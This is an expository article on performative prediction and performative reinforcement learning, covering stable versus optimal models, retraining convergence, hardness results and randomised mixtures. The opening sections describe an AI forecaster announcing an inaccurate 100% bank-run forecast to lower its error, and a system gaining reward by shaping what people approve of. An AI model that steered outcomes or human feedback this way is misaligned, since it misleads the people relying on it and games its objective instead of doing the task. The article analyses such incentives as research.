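# Safety objectives that change with the agent's own policy

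## What changes when an agent's behaviour alters the data it is judged by?

An AI system's objective is usually its expected error or reward over the cases it meets. Standard machine learning theory takes the distribution of those cases as given. But a system's own outputs can change the distribution, so the system can improve its score either by doing the task better or by shifting the distribution toward cases where good scores are easier to get. Researchers call this situation performative prediction. It also arises in several AI safety proposals whose objectives are meant to keep a system honest or harmless.

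Take a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to withdraw their money. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw, so the published probability p affects the true probability, f(p). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give this case an invented response function:

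f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Only three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are accurate once announced. Each is a fixed point, a forecast for which f(p) = p. If the newspaper prints 30%, the true probability becomes about 25%, and if it prints 75%, about 77%. Now suppose that the newspaper grades the forecaster by squared error and that the forecaster knows f. The forecaster scores best by announcing 100%, even though this is inaccurate. A run then follows with probability 94.6%, and the expected squared error is 0.054, against 0.09 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%. If the forecaster had announced 10%, the probability of a run would have been only 10%.

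If a system learns its reward from human feedback and its actions can change that feedback, it can get more reward by shaping what people approve of than by doing what they wanted. The same problem arises when a system is penalised for side effects relative to a baseline state of the world and its actions can shift that baseline.

In all three cases, the objective is an expectation over a reference distribution, and the agent's behaviour changes that distribution. Predictions and policies that do this are called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs an act, while most sentences only describe one.

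A prediction can help make itself come true or prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Follow-up care prompted by a forecast of likely readmission can keep the patient at home. Predictions can change outcomes without anyone gaming the model, as when drivers trying to get home crowd onto the road that a navigation service names as fastest. Forecasts also affect events more as people come to trust them, and people now have good reason to trust AI forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

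### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which opened the field when it first appeared in 2020, represents the whole feedback effect with one function, the distribution map D(θ). The parameters θ are the numbers that determine a model's predictions, and a data point z typically consists of features x and an outcome y. D(θ) is the distribution of z that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

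This description leaves out the mechanism, so it covers both loan applicants who falsify their forms and drivers who change route. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. And it ignores the period of adjustment, which Kehrenberg and colleagues put at hours for traffic and possibly years for loan applicants. In practice, the person deploying the model rarely knows the distribution map D. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had measured one by deploying a range of models in the real world and recording the results. The experiments in this literature use invented maps, or real datasets with an invented response added, so they test the theory's logic better than they measure how large the effect is in practice.

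With D in hand, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ enter twice, once through the predictions and once through the data. To pull the two roles apart, the same paper defines a decoupled risk, which scores one model on the data that another induces:

DPR(φ, θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ)

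Here φ is the model in deployment and θ is the model under evaluation. Setting φ = θ gives back the performative risk.

Two notions of a solution follow. A model is performatively stable, or just stable, if it is the best model for the data it induces, with those data held fixed:

θ_stable minimises DPR(θ_stable, θ) over all θ

Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal, or just optimal, if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

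θ_optimal minimises DPR(θ, θ) over all θ

The newspaper's forecast fits this scheme. The model is a single number, p, and under D(p) a run occurs with probability f(p). If that probability is held fixed, squared error is lowest when the forecast matches it. The stable forecasts are therefore the three fixed points of f, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. The optimal forecast is 100%.

When D is constant, stability and optimality both coincide with the ordinary solution of supervised learning. Otherwise neither implies the other, although an optimal model by definition never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. One can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and checking whether it beats the current one. Current data generally do not settle whether a model is optimal, because that depends on what every other model would have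 brought about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the evidence that reaches the modeller never contradicts the model, even though another model might have had a much lower loss.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name the two routes to a low performative risk learning and steering. Suppose that φ is the current model and θ is a candidate to replace it. Then, trivially,

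PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

Learning reduces the first term, which is the candidate's loss on today's data. Steering reduces the bracketed term, which is the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). A video platform can lower its prediction error by learning what its viewers like, or by steering them towards tastes that are easier to predict.

The same split appears in the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the risk fastest. Write g(z; θ) for the probability density of z under D(θ). The performative risk is the integral of loss(z; θ) g(z; θ) over z, and the product rule gives

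∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇loss(z; θ) g(z; θ) dz + ∫ loss(z; θ) ∇g(z; θ) dz

The first integral, the ordinary term, is the average change in loss on the present data, which standard training computes. The second, the steering term, measures how a change in θ shifts probability between data points, with each point weighted by its loss. If the change moves probability from high-loss cases to low-loss ones, the steering term lowers the risk, even if the predictions get no better.

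A sample of data from the current model is enough to estimate the ordinary term, but not the steering term, which depends on how D would respond to a different model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the steering term by experiment. They assume that the data follow a known family of distributions, deploy a sequence of slightly different models, and measure how the distribution's parameters change with the model. Later papers keep the split but call the steering term the "performative gradient" (*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, 2024) or the indirect effect of the shift (*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, 2026).

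A procedure that follows only the ordinary term can stop at a point where that term is zero. If the loss is convex and the point lies inside the permitted range of parameters, the point is stable. At an optimal point inside the range, the two terms sum to zero. Unless both are zero there, the model is not the best fit to its own data.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies stable points with Nash equilibria and optimal points with Stackelberg equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best one given what the others are doing. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, knowing how the follower will respond. Suppose a bank uses the number of a customer's open credit lines to judge the risk of default, and customers open more of them to qualify. In the Nash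 case, the bank's model is the best fit to customers' current behaviour, which is itself a response to that model. A bank acting as leader would consider how customers would respond to each possible model before choosing one. It might give credit lines less weight than the present data support, because a heavy weight encourages customers to open more of them. The analogy is slightly loose, since D can describe any response, including one that serves nobody's interests, so the "follower" may be a population with no particular goal.

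### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two solutions with a biased coin. Each case has a feature x, equal to +1 or −1. The outcome y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx, and 0 otherwise. The forecast is 1/2 + θx, and the loss is squared error. The constant μ measures how much x reveals about the outcome without feedback, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. When ε is positive, the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling.

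For the stable model, hold the data fixed at those that a model φ induces. The true probability is then 1/2 + (μ + εφ)x. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so the best model for these data is θ = μ + εφ. A stable model is the best model for its own data, which means θ = μ + εθ, and so

θ_stable = μ/(1 − ε)

For the optimal model, θ has to vary in both places at once. The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between forecast and true probability. Because x² = 1, the variance is 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² and the squared gap is (μ + εθ − θ)². Their sum is

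PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The derivative, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

θ_optimal = μ/(1 − 2ε)

The table below gives the results for x = +1 with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. The first row is the model that would be correct if there were no feedback.

| Model | θ | Forecast | True probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback ignored, θ = μ | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
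| Optimal | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The optimal forecast is ten percentage points too high, but it has a lower risk than the stable forecast, which is exactly right. The exaggeration adds 0.01 in squared error, but it also moves the coin further from an even chance, which reduces the variance by more, from 0.179 to 0.160.

The gradient shows the same result. In this example, the ordinary term is 2θ − 2(μ + εθ) and the steering term is −2εθ. At the stable point, the ordinary term is zero and the steering term is −0.133, so raising θ would still reduce the risk. At the optimal point, the terms are +0.2 and −0.2. Someone who deployed the optimal model and then repeatedly retrained it in the usual way, on the data it had produced, would get θ = 0.3, then 0.275, with later values approaching the stable value of 0.267.

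Steering can also favour understated forecasts. When forecasts are self-defeating, with ε = −0.25, the stable forecast for x = +1 is 0.66, which is again accurate. The optimal forecast is 0.633, although the true probability is then 0.667. It scores best because a bolder forecast would bring the outcome closer to an even chance.

Which of the two models is better depends on what the loss represents. Izzo and colleagues treat low performative risk as the real purpose of training, and criticise earlier work for settling on stable points that can be far from that goal. That is reasonable, at least for the lender, when the loss matters in itself, such as money lost on bad loans. The squared error of a forecast rarely matters in itself. People use it because a low error indicates good information when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. In the coin example the forecaster can affect the outcome,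 so a low error no longer indicates good information. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore use the fixed point as their standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on such a forecast when making a decision. They add that one might prefer a very capable forecaster that doesn't consider its influence on the world at all, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy.

### Earlier work on forecasts that change events

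Economists and sociologists knew of the problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. Merton (1948) named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with a parable in which a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money from a sound bank, which then fails. By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also saw that such errors last because the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. In modern terms, the prophecy is at a stable point, where the data it helps produce do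 not count against it.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied formally to Morgenstern in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one behind. Simon said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Both papers showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one public forecast will come true. John Muth built on these proofs in his 1961 work on rational expectations, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). Some critics replied that real societies do not respond continuously and that the result seldom applies.

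The distinction between stable and optimal forecasts was unnecessary in the 1954 papers. In the simple version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present, the forecast fully determines the outcome, so a forecast that comes true has no error and is therefore optimal. When perfect prediction is impossible, a stable forecast may not be optimal. Even an accurate forecast of the coin leaves some error, and a forecaster who can influence the coin can reduce that error by doing so.

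## When does a self-consistent solution exist, and can training find it?

The argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) is simple when there is a single probability to forecast. If f(p) is the probability that results from forecast p, the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because f(p) is always between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and the forecast at that point comes true. In the bank-run example, the gap is +0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1, and it crosses zero at the three fixed points.

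Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can be used to prove that an accurate forecast exists when the forecast covers several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five candidates. Brouwer proved that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. A closed set contains its boundary, and a convex set has no dents or holes. The possible forecasts form such a set, and the public's reaction maps each forecast to the result it brings about. If the reaction is continuous, at least one forecast maps to itself and is therefore accurate.

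The same reasoning applies to models. Let G(θ) denote the model that best fits the data D(θ), so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). A model is stable if G(θ) = θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists if the loss is continuous and is convex in θ (bowl-shaped), the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, and D has a finite sensitivity ε. The result holds for any finite ε, so strong feedback doesn't by itself rule out a stable model.

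Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and it requires continuity. In economics, where the argument began, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a cutoff. A doctor may treat patients whose predicted risk is above some level, and a school may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. The outcome can then change abruptly when the forecast crosses the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (z − θ)², and the outcome z is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

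For any θ, the outcome is either 0 or 1, and the best model for that outcome is the same number, so only 0 and 1 could be stable. But deploying 0 produces the outcome 1, and deploying 1 produces the outcome 0, so there is no stable model. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and every model in the sequence has a loss of 1, the highest possible. There is still an optimal model, θ = 1/2, which has a loss of 1/4.

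### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues also found conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model from any starting point. The conditions limit three numbers.

The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point, it curves upward in θ at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. When γ is large, a small change in the data moves the best model only a little.

The loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the data point or in θ. When β is small, a given shift in the data has little effect on the gradient used to train the model.

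The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the smallest average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

The result depends on the ratio ρ = εβ/γ. For any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖

If ρ is below 1, G is a contraction, meaning that retraining brings any two models closer together. There can then be only one stable model, because retraining would not change the distance between two stable models. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ).

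The proof compares the average gradient of G(θ′) on D(θ′) and on D(θ). On D(θ′) it is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit to those data, at least when G(θ′) lies inside the permitted range. Between D(θ′) and D(θ), the data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement, so the average gradient on D(θ) has size at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Under γ-strong convexity, a model whose average gradient has size g lies within g/γ of the best model. G(θ′) therefore lies within (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ), which is the inequality above.

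For the biased coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ. Squared error gives γ = β = 2 in this example, so ρ equals ε. Starting from θ = 0, which means forecasting 50% in every case, retraining produces

0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656, …

and approaches the stable value of 0.2667. Each round removes exactly three quarters of the remaining distance, just as the theorem predicts in the worst case. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the rate is tight. Under the same conditions, there are problems in which t rounds of retraining shrink the distance no faster than ρ to the power t, up to a constant factor.

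Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues show this for strong convexity with a linear loss, yθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. The model θ = 0 is stable. But if θ is even slightly positive, so is y, and the best response is −1. Retraining then alternates between +1 and −1. This happens for any positive ε, however small, because a linear loss puts the best model at one end of the range unless y is zero.

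Retraining can also fail when ρ is exactly 1. Suppose the outcome is always 1 − θ and the loss is squared error. The model θ = 1/2 is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, then 0, then 1, and so on. Training on the last two datasets together prevents this cycle. After 0 and 1, it gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.563 and 0.406, converging to 1/2. Khorsandi and colleagues analysed this method in a related setting, where sensitivity depends on how much the predictions change rather than how much the parameters change. In the most favourable case, the method raised the limit on the corresponding ratio from 1 to about 1.155. The gain is modest, but it requires no extra data collection if the deployer has kept the old data.

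These conditions exclude many common cases. Any cutoff at which the outcome jumps makes D infinitely sensitive. Linear regression with several features fails the strong convexity condition as stated, because a single data point leaves some combinations of parameters undetermined. When the deployer has only samples from D(θ), the original proof requires the number of samples per round to grow exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

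### Feedback stronger than the limit

Retraining can still converge when the ratio is above 1. In the bank-run example, f rises by at most 1.245 per unit of p, so ρ = 1.245. A newspaper that starts at 30% and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability will print 25%, then 20%, and approach 10%. If it starts at 75%, it will approach 90%. It reaches 60% this way only by starting there. Because the forecast has only one parameter, the newspaper could also find 60% by searching for the point where the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability changes sign.

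With many parameters there may be no such shortcut. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for ρ just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. A typical one involves an enormous network of one-way links, in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. One must exist because the given path has to stop somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

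Finding a Nash equilibrium is the best-known PPAD-complete problem. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose their moves at random, and his proof also uses a fixed-point theorem. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium in general. Because both problems are PPAD-complete, an efficient algorithm for either would give efficient algorithms for the other and for every other problem in PPAD.

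Anagnostides and colleagues reach this result by hiding hard problems inside mild feedback. Take the loss ½‖θ − z‖² and let the outcome be z = g(θ). The best model for an outcome z is z itself, so retraining replaces θ with g(θ), and the stable models are the fixed points of g. Now take a continuous map h whose fixed points are hard to find, and a small number λ, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λh(θ)

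The maps g and h have the same fixed points. Because g moves each point only slightly, its sensitivity is at most 1 + λL, where L is the sensitivity of h. The sensitivity of g equals ρ here, so anyone who could find stable models for ρ slightly above 1 could also find the fixed points of h.

If g moves a point by δ, h moves it by δ/λ, so a solver has to be more precise the closer ρ is to 1. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's gradient-based measure, the problem is already hard for ρ up to about 1.07. Neither quadratic loss nor an affine response, in which the outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, makes the problem easier.

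The same paper gives a lower bound that does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD. An algorithm that can only submit a model and see what retraining would return needs, in the worst case, a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that works slightly above 1, by about the fourth power of the tolerance, so the boundary is not exactly at 1.

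These are worst-case results about feedback designed to be difficult. They show that no general method can be both efficient and reliable unless PPAD turns out to be easy, but they don't show that borrowers or voters behave in such a contrived way. Anagnostides and colleagues left open whether stable models are hard to find in the standard setting, where applicants alter their features to pass a classifier, and they suspect that this case is easier.

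Regularisation, which penalises parameters far from some default value, can counter strong feedback by increasing γ until ρ falls below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also eliminate the equilibria worth finding. The bank run illustrates how. Suppose the newspaper adds a penalty of 0.25(p − 0.5)² to the squared error. This lowers ρ from 1.245 to 0.996, but the three accurate forecasts are no longer equilibria. Repeated retraining instead converges from any starting point to a forecast of 28.5%, and when the newspaper prints that, the true probability of a run is 23.1%.

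### Mixing several models

Both the threshold example and the hardness result concern a single model. The deployer could instead draw a model at random from a mixture at each deployment. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. In the notation of the decoupled risk, this means that for every θ,

average of DPR(φ, φ) ≤ average of DPR(φ, θ)

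where both averages run over the models φ in the mixture. If the left side exceeds the right by at most δ for every θ, the mixture is δ-stable.

Not every mixture is close to stable. In the threshold example, an equal mixture of the models 0 and 1 has a loss of 1, because each model produces the outcome opposite to its prediction. Half the resulting outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the constant model 1/2 would have had a loss of only 1/4 on the same data. In an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.51, the first model produces the outcome 1 and has a loss of 0.25, while the second produces the outcome 0 and has a loss of 0.2601. The average loss is about 0.255, and the best constant model, again 1/2, would have had 0.25, so this mixture is stable to within about 0.005. Moving the second model closer to 1/2 makes the gap as small as one likes, but never zero.

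Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show how to find such mixtures without knowing how people respond. Their method comes from online learning, where a learner plays a repeated game. In round t the learner chooses θ_t, and then an opponent who has seen θ_t chooses a loss function ℓ_t. The learner's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = [ℓ_1(θ_1) + … + ℓ_T(θ_T)] − min over θ of [ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_T(θ)]

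Regret measures how much better the learner could have done by playing the best single θ in every round. A no-regret algorithm makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the opponent does, so regret per round goes to zero. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is one such algorithm when the losses are convex.

A population can take the opponent's place, because an algorithm that can handle a hostile opponent who sees its move can also handle a population that only reacts to it. In each round the learner deploys θ_t, observes one data point z_t from D(θ_t), and incurs the loss of θ_t on it. After T rounds, the learner mixes θ_1, …, θ_T with equal weight. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is Regret(T)/T-stable for any distribution map, as long as the loss is bounded and the algorithm is deterministic.

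To see why, pick any fixed rival θ. Let a_t be the loss of θ_t on the observed point z_t minus the loss of θ on the same point, and let A_t be the average of this difference over all of D(θ_t). The mixture's shortfall against θ is the average of the A_t. Now

A_1 + … + A_T = (a_1 + … + a_T) + [(A_1 − a_1) + … + (A_T − a_T)]

The sum of the a_t is at most the regret. Each term A_t − a_t in the bracket has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, because the earlier data determine θ_t and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). These terms therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has an expected value of zero. Dividing by T gives the result. The argument doesn't require continuity or weak feedback. The bound holds on average over repeated runs. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo also assume that the loss doesn't change too steeply with θ, and they add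 an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

Ordinary retraining needs only a small change to fit this scheme. In the threshold example, retraining on the latest outcome alone alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose that the deployer instead trains on all past outcomes, starting from 1/2. The models are then

1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, …

Every second model is 1/2, and the others decrease towards 1/2. The mixture of all these models is stable to within 0.018 after 100 rounds, when the theorem guarantees 0.056, and to within about 0.002 after 1,000 rounds. The individual models never stop changing, so the deployer has to keep drawing from the whole mixture instead of using only the newest model.

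The bound on instability shrinks roughly as 1/T for strongly convex losses, and Farina and Perdomo obtain a similar rate for linear and logistic regression with a different algorithm. For other convex losses, gradient descent gives a rate of 1/√T. The theorem also extends to several learners who shape the same data, such as competing navigation apps. If each runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint record of their models is approximately stable for all learners. Earlier results for this case required a combined measure of all learners' feedback to stay below 1, which becomes harder as more learners join.

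*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) later gave a shorter proof that nearly stable mixtures exist when the loss is convex. The proof uses a game in which one player, the mixer, chooses a mixture, and the other chooses a rival model that tries to beat the mixture on the data produced by deploying it. If the rival is chosen first, the mixer can deploy that same model, and the result is a draw. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not change the game's value. So even when the mixture is chosen first, the mixer can keep every rival's advantage arbitrarily small.

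### Calibrated forecasts

Readers of a forecast may care more about whether it is accurate than about how its loss compares with that of rival models. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies accuracy for forecasts that affect outcomes but not features, using calibration as the standard. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 70% of the cases given a forecast of 70%. Multicalibration requires the same within many groups of cases. Formally, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test function c in some chosen collection.

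Perdomo proved that a randomised forecaster can achieve this however outcomes react to each forecast, even if the reaction jumps suddenly. For suitable algorithms, the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases observed. If the outcome is binary and the loss is squared error, a forecaster that passes tests built from a set of rival models is also stable against those rivals. The later theorem on no-regret algorithms drops the restrictions on outcomes and features, but it guarantees only stability, not calibration.

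Randomising also helps when no single forecast is correct. Suppose that forecasting a probability p makes the true probability p + 0.01 when p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. Every forecast is then wrong by one percentage point. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and 50.01% produces true probabilities of 51% and 49.01%, so the average forecast equals the average outcome. A reader who kept separate records for 50% and 50.01% would still see that each forecast is wrong by a point. The forecaster passes only tests that change gradually with p and therefore treat the two numbers almost alike.

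Vladimir Vovk and colleagues devised an algorithm in 2005 that achieves such calibration. For each possible forecast p, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and forecasts. It then announces a p at which the weighted errors cancel, or 0 or 1 if they cancel nowhere. The weights vary continuously with p, so the total cannot change sign without passing through zero. This is the 1954 argument again, except that only the forecaster's weights need to be continuous, so the public can react abruptly.

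### What randomising costs, and what it leaves open

A lender who draws models from a mixture may treat two identical applicants differently. Building the mixture with gradient descent to a tolerance of δ also takes on the order of 1/δ² deployments, or about 10,000 for δ = 0.01, ignoring constants. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

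Their second method needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerance. After each deployment, the average gradient on the new data rules out about half of the remaining rivals, all of which cannot improve on the deployed model. Once the remaining region is small enough, no rival can beat all the deployed models by more than δ, and the mixture weights can be calculated without further deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove that this number of deployments is close to the minimum when δ is below 1/d. The method suits small models that must be very accurate. For a neural network with billions of parameters, d log(1/δ) is far larger than 1/δ² at any ordinary tolerance.

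When ρ is at most 1, the deployer can avoid randomising by averaging the parameters in the mixture that this second method produces, which gives a single approximately stable model. This does not work in the threshold example. The average there is close to 1/2, but deploying any single model near 1/2 produces an outcome of either 0 or 1, and retraining would move the model toward that outcome.

Convexity is a more serious limit, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Farina and Perdomo give an example with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when θ is far from the data z. In their example, every mixture of models falls short of stability by at least 1/4. This can happen if θ is between 0 and 1 and the data always land exactly on the deployed θ. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, but for any mixture, at least one of θ = 0 and θ = 1 would have had an average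 loss at least 1/4 lower on the same data.

The mixture result also assumes that people respond to the model the deployer drew, not to the lottery that selected it. A student, for example, reacts only to the forecast about her. If people learned of the lottery and changed their behaviour because of it, the data would no longer come from D(θ), and the guarantee would no longer apply. A stable mixture, like a single stable model, need not be optimal. When the data depend on every model deployed so far, the no-regret proof still holds, but it compares the learner with other models on the history that actually occurred, not on the history those models would have produced.

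## Does the answer change when the agent acts over many steps?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step, receives a reward and moves to another state, and its action affects which states it faces later. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, in which a reward t steps away counts δ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor δ is below 1, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

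In standard reinforcement learning theory, an agent's actions influence which states it reaches, but the reward for each action in each state and the probabilities of the states that follow are fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car once they know how it drives. Rewards may change because developers retrain a reward model on feedback that the policy has influenced.

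V(φ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the rules that result from deploying policy φ. As in prediction, π is stable if no other policy does better under π's own rules, and optimal if V(π, π) is as high as possible. Mandal and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show that stable and optimal policies can differ. Suppose the policy takes action a with probability p, and the reward is 0.5 − 0.2p for a and 0.5 + 0.2p for b. The only stable policy is always to take b, which earns 0.5 per step. A policy with p = 0.25 earns an average of 0.525 per step, because sometimes taking a raises the reward for b. But the reward is then 0.55 for b and only 0.45 for a, so retraining would drop a and lose the benefit.

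Mandal and colleagues proved that a stable policy exists if rewards and transition probabilities have finite sensitivity to the policy. Retraining converges if the learner also adds a penalty, with a large enough weight λ, that favours spreading visits over many states and actions. With ten states and δ = 0.9, the required λ is about 190 million times the sensitivity of the transitions. But in their grid-world experiments, where other agents could give up some reward to override the learner's moves, λ = 1 was enough when those agents responded smoothly to the learner's policy, though not when they responded very sharply.

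### Local and global stability

For one-shot prediction with convex losses, a no-regret algorithm produces a nearly stable mixture however abruptly people react. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asked whether mixtures of policies also provide stability when the agent acts over many steps. The learner draws a policy π from the mixture for each run, and the rules respond to the policy drawn. The mixture is globally stable if no other fixed policy π′ would have earned more on average under the same rules.

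A standard identity breaks the rival's advantage down by state. Let A(s) be the expected gain from letting π′ choose the action once in state s and then going back to π. Then

V(π, π′) − V(π, π) = [1/(1 − δ)] × sum over s of w′(s) A(s)

where w′(s) is the discounted share of time that the rival would spend in s. Local stability uses the same formula with w(s), the share of time that the deployed policy spends there. For a single policy, a zero local gap means that no small change of policy would raise the reward to first order under the current rules.

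The choice of weights matters because a rival policy that changes several decisions at once may reach states that the deployed policy seldom or never visits. Mandal's example is a survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. The agent chooses between two actions at each of H stages, and if it survives them all, it earns a reward of 1 per step forever. Under rules A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run with probability q. Under rules B, the two actions swap roles. The rules that apply are always the ones under which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

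With two stages and q = 1, a wrong action is always fatal. If the deployed policy always chooses action 1, Rules B apply and every run ends at the first stage. Changing only the first action gains nothing, because the run would then end at the second stage. Changing only the second action has no weight in the local comparison, because runs under this policy never reach the second stage. The policy is therefore exactly locally stable, even though a policy that always chooses action 2 would always survive under the same rules.

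When q is below 1, a mixture can come arbitrarily close to local stability. Half the time the learner deploys a policy that chooses action 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, which brings about rules B, and half the time it deploys one with probability slightly below 1/2, which brings about rules A. The two policies reach each stage equally often, so on average neither action looks better there. But a rival that always chooses action 1 reaches the late stages more often under A, where its choice is right, than under B, so weighting by the rival's visits favors the cases in which it does well.

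No mixture is globally stable in this example if there are at least two stages. If a policy chooses action 1 with probability y at some stage, its chances of passing that stage under A and B are 1 − q(1 − y) and 1 − qy. Their product is highest at y = 1/2, where it equals (1 − q/2)². Since the worse set of rules always applies, no deployed policy can survive all H stages with probability above (1 − q/2)^H. Now consider two rivals, one that always chooses action 1 and one that always chooses action 2. Under either set of rules, one of them is certain to survive and the other survives with probability (1 − q)^H. Their average is higher than the deployed policy's limit, so at least one of them beats any given mixture. For q = 0.2, the survival probabilities are:

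| Stages | Highest for any deployed policy | Average of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

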